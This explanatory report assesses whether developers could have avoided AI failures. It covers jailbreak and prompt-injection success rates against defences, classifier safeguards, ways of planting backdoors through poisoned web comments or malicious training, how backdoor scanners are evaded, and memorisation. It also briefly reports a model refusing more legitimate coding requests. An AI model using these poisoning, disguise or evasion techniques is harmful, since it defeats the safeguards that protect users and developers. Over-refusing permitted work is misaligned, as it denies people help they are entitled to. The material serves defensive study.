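| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

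Only 2% of attacks on MetaSecAlign had succeeded in a standard fixed test. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 people. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results mean that a low failure rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of q, the failure rate after a measure is applied, when attackers can adapt. A developer who adopted one of these defences because of its published figures might have prevented very little. However, Nasr and colleagues were testing whether the defences could be broken at all, and deliberately ignored the resources this would take. They also guided their search with the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider attacking a commercial service might not see. A defence that can always be broken eventually can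 still stop casual attackers, as Nasr and colleagues say of detectors.

### What the best safeguards achieve

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough published test of a stronger defence. Anthropic, where the researchers work, trains classifiers to recognise requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier classifiers read the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers got round them by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in disguised language that made sense only with the prompt. The new classifiers therefore read the answer together with the prompt.

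Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the final system works in two stages. The first is a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes as it writes. This adds almost no compute. If the total looks suspicious, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, the system runs a separate language model and combines the two scores. The probe also avoids one of Ball and colleagues' assumptions, since it has access to the model's internals.

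Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
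| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. The improvement in robustness is less certain than the reduction in computing. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four high-risk attacks, so finding only one could partly be luck. Specialists outside the bounty programme found methods that broke the two-stage version, though this took much effort and automated tools.

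Attackers who have to use disguise to get past classifiers may also get a less capable assistant. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, scored 74% on a hard science test, but its score fell to 49% and 32% under two methods of disguise that beat the older classifiers.

As safeguards get cheaper, a failure that was forgivable one year can become avoidable the next, as with Christey's format string flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the system, which raised computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The earlier example assumed 100 million requests and a loss of $30 for each useful request refused. If all the refused requests were useful, refusals would cost users $11.4 million with the first version and $1.5 million with the final system. A safeguard that prevented $5 million of harm would therefore have failed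 the test at the start of 2025 but could have passed it a year later.

Developers still report success against known attacks. After a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls, the company added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the classifier will also block the next technique.

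### How persistence changes the figures

A prompt injection attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can succeed often when repeated. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rates are lower, which suggests that some attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them, while others succeed fairly quickly. The calculation in the first section assumed independence, so at least here it overstates how much repeated attempts help the attacker, although they still help a lot.

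The attack success rate for a given set of weights also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, without any added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the task constant.

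Later models resisted attacks better. In July 2026, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With zero failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, and new attacks may succeed more often than those tested. Even so, the result is strong evidence that some models are harder to fool than others.

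### What comparable models reveal

Comparing models gives the best available estimate of what developers could have avoided, but it is better at showing that a weakness was avoidable than that it was unavoidable. If one developer's model fails much less often than another's on the same task at the same time, somebody probably knew how to do better. A failure shared by every model may have been impossible to prevent, or perhaps nobody tried to prevent it, as happened for years with SQL injection.

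In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave seven small open models the same 250 prompts. The five models below are similar in size, at 7 to 9 billion weights. Each figure is the share of the 50 prompts of that type that drew a harmful or partly harmful reply.

| Model | Plain request | Role-play | Hypothetical scenario | Claimed override of the rules | Disguised wording |
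|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 62% | 94% | 36% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 6% | 66% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 14% | 56% | 4% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 6% | 26% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 2% | 18% | 2% | 64% |

Mistral-7B responded harmfully to nearly half of the plain requests, while three of the other models responded harmfully to none. Its developer could almost certainly have avoided most of those failures, in the narrow sense that a method existed, since other companies were already training models to refuse such requests. Whether the method was worth its drawbacks is less clear, because Niloy and Rahaman didn't measure how often each model refused harmless requests. Failure rates also varied widely for hypothetical scenarios, from 18% to 94%. With disguised wording, even the best model failed 56% of the time, and none of these developers seems to have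 had a good defense.

The exact figures are uncertain because another language model judged the replies, nobody has yet properly checked its ratings against people's, and it rated most of the bad replies as only partly harmful. A cruder judge gave Llama-3.1-8B an overall rate of 41% instead of 18%, largely because it misclassified refusals as harmful answers. The difference on plain requests is probably too large to be an artefact, but the difference on disguised requests could turn out to be much smaller.

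Versions of a single model make a cleaner comparison. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version that, with the external classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and by November 6 OpenAI had supplied an updated version that refused every one.

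This weakness was about as avoidable as a flaw in a model can be, because an earlier model lacked it and the developer could repair it within a week. It would have mattered only if the classifiers failed, since every version with full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio describes the versions as different configurations of one underlying model, so the repair may not have changed the main body of weights.

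A test of four models as browser agents helps separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the safeguards around them. Anthropic attacked each model with combinations of known injection techniques, first with the model on its own and then with Anthropic's improved safeguards added. The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
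| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |

Choosing the best set of weights instead of the worst prevented about 40% of the successful attacks. Adding the safeguards prevented at least 80% for every model. On these figures, NVIDIA is right that most of the protection comes from the safeguards, but wrong if it means that the weights make no difference. Not all of the 40% is avoidable, since Opus 4.5 is larger and more expensive than the other models.

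Training that makes a model more cautious can also make it less useful. Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it also refuses more legitimate ones.

Even with these measures in place, an attacker with skill, time and many attempts can still succeed. Researchers have worked on adversarial inputs for more than a decade, and companies pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, so this part of the weakness is hard to blame on neglect. For now it is a residual risk in the weights, and a developer can reduce the damage mainly by limiting what the model can do.

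A developer that publishes its weights can count on only the smaller gains, which come from training. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, to the public as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Mythos. Anthropic can do this because it runs the model itself.

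## Backdoors: whether a careful developer could prevent or find them

A backdoor is a weakness that somebody deliberately put in the weights, whereas a jailbreak exploits one that nobody wanted. Even NVIDIA, which blames the application for most weaknesses, doesn't blame it for backdoors. How much the developer is to blame depends on who planted the backdoor.

The party that trains a model may also plant a backdoor in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret way of altering any application so that the model approves it, for example by changing the last digits of the amount requested. It then sells this service to applicants. The company could have avoided the backdoor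 by not planting it, but whether the bank could have avoided it is a harder question.

An honest developer may instead collect text that an outsider wrote to plant a backdoor. That developer is a victim, but still chose what to collect and how to filter it.

A developer may also build on someone else's weights, such as a free model or an adapter (a small file of extra weights that tailors a model to a particular task). Those weights may already contain a backdoor. The developer did not control the training but chose whose weights to use and whether to inspect them.

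### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In one training example out of eight, however, the question began with a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer was the user's suggestion, right or wrong. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, a model trained this way answers Lima, but it answers Quito when the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:". Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because the model is as accurate as a clean one on questions without the phrase.

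The small model from the first section, y = 3x + 1, shows why the two behaviours can coexist. Give it another weight, w, and another input, t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it isn't:

output = 3x + 1 + w × t

The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (output − target) × t. In a clean example t is 0, so the slope is 0 and training doesn't change w, however many clean examples there are. If poisoned examples have targets that are 100 too high, the clean examples keep the other two weights fixed, and the step size is 0.1, each poisoned example closes a fifth of the remaining gap between w and 100. The value of w goes from 0 to 20, then to 36, and reaches about 89 after ten poisoned examples and 99 after twenty.

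A real model has no weight reserved for the trigger, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. But the example suggests that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for instance, tested shares of 0.1% and lower. If an attacker needs a fixed share, large models are fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison. For a model with 13 billion weights, 0.1% would be about 260 million tokens, or some 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

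Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

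Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of the text it produced. An increase of even 50 indicates visibly damaged text.

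Training on 100 poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor in any model, but training on 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The same pattern appeared in two other settings:

- **A change of language.** Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. When training continued on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.
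- **Harmful requests.** They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent.

The pre-training experiments covered only harmless behaviours. Anthropic explains that gibberish is easy to measure in a model fresh from pre-training, whereas more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, usually show up reliably only after fine-tuning. Earlier work found complex behaviours harder to implant, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for them or for much larger models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

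Still, given this result, a developer who relies on clean text to make a few hundred bad documents harmless now needs some evidence that it will. Before October 2025, a developer could reasonably have assumed that a vast amount of clean text was enough.

### Getting poisoned text into the training data

An outsider also has to get those documents into the training data, which Anthropic thinks was always the main obstacle. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to an attack first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the model.

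Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) estimated how often text posted in the comments of public web pages would reach a training set. They looked for comment sections in about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They replaced existing comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, not on the live sites, and ran the copies through the published filters of an open model.

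| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting. They also tested advertisements, which also let strangers put text on a page, and found that they pose no threat to this kind of pipeline because their content never reaches the extracted text.

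The filters did little to stop the attack specifically, because they select whole pages by quality, and a page with a planted comment fared only slightly worse than one with genuine comments. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, treat pages that accept anonymous posts with more suspicion, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added.

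An imperfect filter can still be useful. If it removed 90% of planted comments, the attacker would need to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. An attacker who didn't know about the filter would get only 25 documents through, and in the 2025 experiment even 100 were too few. But nobody seems to have measured what share of planted comments these filters would catch, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

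Later training may also help. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. The largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples. That is encouraging, but the planted preference was a bias that affected ordinary answers, which later training can correct. A backdoor affects answers only when its trigger is present, so clean training has less to correct, as with w in the small model.

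Filtering can also fail outright. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poisoned fine-tuning set that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, although audits of the trained model sometimes detected the poisoning.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

The bank is worse off than a developer who filters public text, because the bank never controlled the training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Their two constructions protect the backdoor against different kinds of inspection.

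One uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The backdoor works like this:

1. The trainer starts with an honest model and treats each input as two parts, a message m and some leftover digits z that hardly matter to the decision.
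2. The trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the model. If z is a valid signature of m, the checker takes over and gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise the honest model answers.
3. To get a loan approved, the trainer signs m with the secret key and writes the signature into z.

The bank could find the backdoor by testing only if it hit on a valid signature by chance. Suppose random digits pass the check with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸. A bank that tried a billion applications a second for the age of the universe would then have roughly a one in a trillion chance of triggering the backdoor. Seeing some doctored applications wouldn't help the bank make a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

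The proof depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them. The construction works for any model, but the backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only if the bank queries the model without examining its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, so an expert who read the weights might notice it.

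The other construction withstands even a full reading of the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much simpler kind of network:

answer = the sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application then shifts the angle in every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this flips the sign of every term and therefore of the answer.

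Distinguishing these vectors from ones honestly generated at random is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. However, this backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees the same application before and after it is changed to trigger the backdoor can subtract one version from the other to get k.

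Developers train all of a language model's layers, so this construction doesn't apply directly to language models. Khilar cites later proofs that extend undetectability to some image models and some deeper networks, but these proofs also assume that an attacker constructs the weights.

The bank can't rely on further training to erase a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but the slope of the error is zero for every weight, which means the usual training step changes nothing. The bank might find this lack of change suspicious, but noticing it wouldn't remove the backdoor.

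### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer can also try to remove backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n, and gets some sums wrong. Take n = 100 and suppose that somebody has corrupted the answer to 37 + 45. Instead of asking for that sum, pick a random number, say 62, and ask three other questions:

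- 37 + 62 = 99
- 45 − 62 = 83 (that is, −17 + 100)
- 99 + 83 = 82 (that is, 182 − 100)

The answer is right, and the program was never given the sum that the attacker had corrupted. If 15% of answers are wrong at random, all three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, and nobody has to find out which sums are corrupted.

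The same idea can remove backdoors from a model if the true answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function in a class that includes shallow decision trees. The condition is on the true answers, so the model's maker can be as malicious as they like. Some loan decisions might meet this condition. But nobody knows how to break up a request for an essay or a computer program into random requests and combine the replies, so the method can't yet protect a language model.

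A more familiar defence is to add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested this in 2022, on the condition that the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. According to the 2024 work, that condition is a serious weakness because an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the model's answers to everything near it, which makes the average wrong too.

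### Whether the theorem reaches poisoned data

The outsider who posts comments can only supply training examples, so they can't build a signature checker into the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows that this limit affects whether an attacker can install a rule for recognizing triggers that the defender can't reconstruct. The proof covers backdoors whose rule reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples, including most of the language model backdoors that researchers have studied.

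Suppose training on some number of labelled examples installs the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and test whether the resulting model fires on a given input. This is a way to learn the rule, and it errs no more often than the attacker's model does. So the defender can reconstruct any rule that poisoned labels can install. It follows that poisoned labels can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples, such as a digital signature check.

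Kaneko tested this on four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

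| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on. They had memorised many of those lists without learning the rule, so the backdoor did not work on new ones.

This is good news for developers who filter public data, but Kaneko proves less than the title might suggest. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a developer who had those would already know about the backdoor. The proof doesn't show that a developer can detect a backdoor, find even one trigger, or remove the behaviour. It also doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the weights or the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions, or who tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

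A further experiment suggests that defenders can sometimes find examples themselves. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then tested which ones activated the backdoor in the model. The resulting examples were good enough to reconstruct rules with up to eight strings, but the method usually failed with ten.

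### What detectors found in 2026

In principle, then, a developer can find a backdoor planted by an outsider but may not be able to find one planted by a malicious trainer. Developers who download weights have to rely in practice on existing scanners. Three studies from 2026 tested different kinds of scanner.

Khilar looks for a trigger without running the suspect model. The scan subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned one. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens the model knows, it measures how strongly the difference acts on that token, then compares the result with what happens in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

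score = (effect on this token − average effect in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

The comparison is necessary because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In the example above, the top-scoring token was "ledger".

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors an adapter while it runs. It measures the adapter's internal activity on 40 ordinary prompts, finds the 5% of places where that activity is steadiest, and rejects any later prompt that causes an unusual spike there.

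In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) aim to identify the hidden behaviour. Their best method turns the difference between the two models' weights into a ranked list of words and checks whether a word that names the behaviour comes near the top.

| | Weight scan (Khilar's) | Adapter monitor (LoRAScan) | Ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two, of about 360 million weights | Five, of 7 to 13 billion | One, of 4 billion |
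| Triggers | Short phrases | Words, phrases and combinations | From a rare string to the topic of a prompt |
| Detection | A trigger word came first in 14 of 14 models | 98.5% of triggered prompts | A telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings |
| False alarms | 0 of 6 clean models | 3.4% of clean prompts | No rate given |
| Attacker who knew the method | Detection fell to 0 of 2 | No test | Every method failed against some evasion |

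When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty for scoring highly on the scan, the scan never ranked the trigger first, yet the backdoor still worked on every attempt and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat methods that compare models' outputs or internal activity by training the backdoored model to behave like the base model on ordinary prompts. Their weight-based method withstood that, but it failed when the attacker rearranged the weights without changing the model's behaviour. A developer could use both kinds of method, but an attacker could also combine the two evasions.

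False alarms are also a problem. The adapter monitor's false alarm rate of 3.4% is nearly 70 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final classifiers refused. In the earlier example of 100 million requests worth $30 each, false alarms at that rate would cost users about $102 million. A developer could avoid much of that loss by sending flagged prompts to the trusted base model without the adapter. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that some detections were spurious. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in a control model that was trained on data containing the trigger but had no backdoor.

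These results come from small models or from adapters, and scanning may get harder as models grow. Khilar reports that a method for classifying adapters by their weights perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a model with 7 billion, it rated a poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Methods that run the model can do better, and one found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

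Finding a trigger doesn't remove the backdoor. Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In tests by Obidov and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean examples cut the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 9%, but the unwanted behaviour on prompts without a trigger rose from 3.2% to 7.8%.

### What a careful developer can be expected to do

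Keeping provenance records is the easiest precaution to justify. A developer can record where and when it collected each document, who published each set of weights, and a fingerprint of each file. This costs little compared with training a model. It protects against tampering in transit, but not against a planted comment or a backdoor that the publisher put in. If a backdoor is found, the developer can also use the records to identify which data to remove and which other models might have the same problem.

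Developers who train on public text should also filter it for material an attacker may have planted. Since 2025 they have had reason to think that a few hundred documents could be enough to create a backdoor, and since July 2026 they have had a list of measures against one likely route. Treating anonymous comments more strictly than the page around them seems a modest burden. Nobody has measured the failure rate with and without a given filter, so it would be hard to show that the filter would have prevented a particular backdoor. But a developer who collected text indiscriminately and checked only its general quality would have a weak defence against a charge of carelessness.

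Whether a careful developer could prevent or find a backdoor in acquired weights depends on the source of the weights and the scanner. Setting up the adapter monitor took about 12 seconds per adapter, so skipping the scan on an adapter from an anonymous source would have saved a developer almost no time. A simple backdoor that a public tool finds in minutes comes close to Christey's idea of an unforgivable flaw, at least once the tool is well known. Most of these tools are too new for anyone to have been expected to use them before late 2026. A prepared attacker can also evade them, so a clean scan is a poor reason to trust an unknown supplier.

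These precautions don't cover the bank's case. If the bank only needs computing power, it can specify the training method, supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the instructions. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that the approach doesn't yet cover a customer who is also paying for the company's expertise. Otherwise the bank can choose a supplier with a reputation and assets to lose, and have people check large loans. The bank still bears some risk, although the company could have avoided it simply by not planting the backdoor.

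## Memorization: what learning requires and what carelessness adds

A published model can memorize and output somebody's address even if its developer is honest and nobody tampered with the training data. Some of this memorization seems necessary for an accurate model, but much of the rest comes from how developers prepare their data.

### How researchers measure it

Memorised text is *extractable* if some prompt gets the model to reproduce it word for word, or nearly so. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the standard test in *Extracting books from production language models*. A tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and counts a success if the model continues with exactly the other 50.

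Few successes can be due to luck. If the model had an even chance of guessing each token, it would get all 50 right less than once in a quadrillion attempts. To repeat a passage half the time, it must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6%. But a model can complete text that anyone could continue, such as a list of consecutive numbers, without having memorised it.

A failed test proves much less than a successful one, since another prompt might have worked, or the weights might contain the passage even though the model refuses to recite it. The test also assumes that the tester already has half the passage. That is realistic for a widely sold novel, but a stranger looking for a private letter won't have its first 50 tokens. Extraction rates are therefore a better measure of what the weights contain than of how often someone will extract it.

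### Why an accurate model has to memorise something

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the main argument that some memorization is necessary. The argument concerns data in which a few categories are common and a great many are rare.

Suppose a developer trains a model to name birds from 1,000 photographs. Common species account for 79% of all the bird photographs people take. Two hundred uncommon species each account for 1 in every 1,000 photographs, or 20% in total, and 1,000 very rare species each account for 1 in every 100,000, or 1% in total. On average, about 74 of the uncommon species and 10 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once in the training data.

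The model can get those 84 photographs right only by memorising their labels, since nothing else in the data gives the names. Suppose one photograph of a species is enough for the model to recognise it next time. Memorising the 74 uncommon species then lets it name an extra 7.4% of future photographs, while memorising the ten very rare species adds only 0.01%. Forgetting those ten would barely reduce its accuracy, but the training data has one photograph of each of the 84 species, so it doesn't show which ten are very rare. The model therefore has to memorise all 84 or lose most of the 7.4%.

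Feldman measures the memorization of a single example by comparing two training runs:

memorization = P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it)

This is close to 1 for the only photograph of an uncommon species and close to 0 for a robin among fifty other robins, because the model would have recognised that robin anyway.

His theorem puts a price on not fitting the single examples. On average,

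error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of single examples the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a category, and E is the average over categories. The term α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a category appears exactly once, so τ is the average frequency of categories that appear exactly once. For the birds, τ is about 0.00088, and 84 times that is 7.4%.

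Feldman also works out a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 categories that follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the examples are then the only ones in their category, and a model that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. In later experiments on standard image collections, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from the training data made models significantly less accurate. In many cases, one unusual training image helped the model classify one similar test image.

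This theorem is about labels, and remembering that a certain photograph shows a gull is very different from reciting an address. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) go further in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They construct variants of two ordinary tasks, predicting the next symbol in a sequence and labelling clusters. For these variants, every sufficiently accurate training method, whatever the type of model, must store nearly all the information in a large subset of its examples, even though most of that information is useless for the task.

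The intuition is that a single example doesn't show which of its details matter. From one photograph of a rare gull, a learner can't tell whether the pale wingtip, the scratched beak or the ring on its leg marks the species, so it has to keep all three. A photograph of another gull of the same species without a ring would show that the ring was irrelevant.

Brown and colleagues chose tasks that require memorization, and real data may require less of it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds memorization necessary in settings with only one relevant example. Feldman notes that when a category has many examples, a learner can usually infer the label of one from the others. So the theory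 does not imply that a model must memorize a paragraph that appears in its training data a thousand times.

### Repetition and its removal

Yet models recite those paragraphs most readily. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that the share of training text they could extract grew with model size, the number of times the text appeared in the data, and prompt length. Each relationship was roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 copies to 100 increased the share about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

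Prompt length doesn't change the weights, only how much of their contents a tester sees. Developers choose the model's size and how many copies of a text to keep in the training data. A smaller model is less capable, but removing the hundredth copy of a web page would lose little.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee and colleagues had already tried removing duplicates. They found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same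 or better accuracy.

Few safety measures meet the test of avoidability as well as removing duplicates from the training data. Most of the measures in earlier sections cost money, made the model refuse useful requests, or both. Removing duplicates takes some computing at the start but saves some later, and if anything it makes the model slightly better, so almost any harm from reciting the duplicated text is enough to justify it. Since 2021, developers have also been able to read about both the problem and the remedy for free, which meets Christey's documentation criterion.

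Removing duplicate documents leaves some repetition, because a program that compares whole documents will miss a famous paragraph quoted on thousands of different pages. Lee and colleagues therefore also searched for repeated passages. But that search can miss a quotation with a few words changed, and a developer who trains on the same data several times reintroduces the repetition.

### Differential privacy

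Removing duplicates makes memorization rarer without ruling it out for any particular text. Differential privacy comes with a proof. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except for one record, and let S be any set of models that training might produce, such as all the models that recite a certain phone number. A training method is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

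P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the model, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. If both are 0, the model can't learn anything from the record. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so if a model that never saw the phone number would produce it with probability one in a million, a model that did see it would do so with probability at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the guarantee offers little protection.

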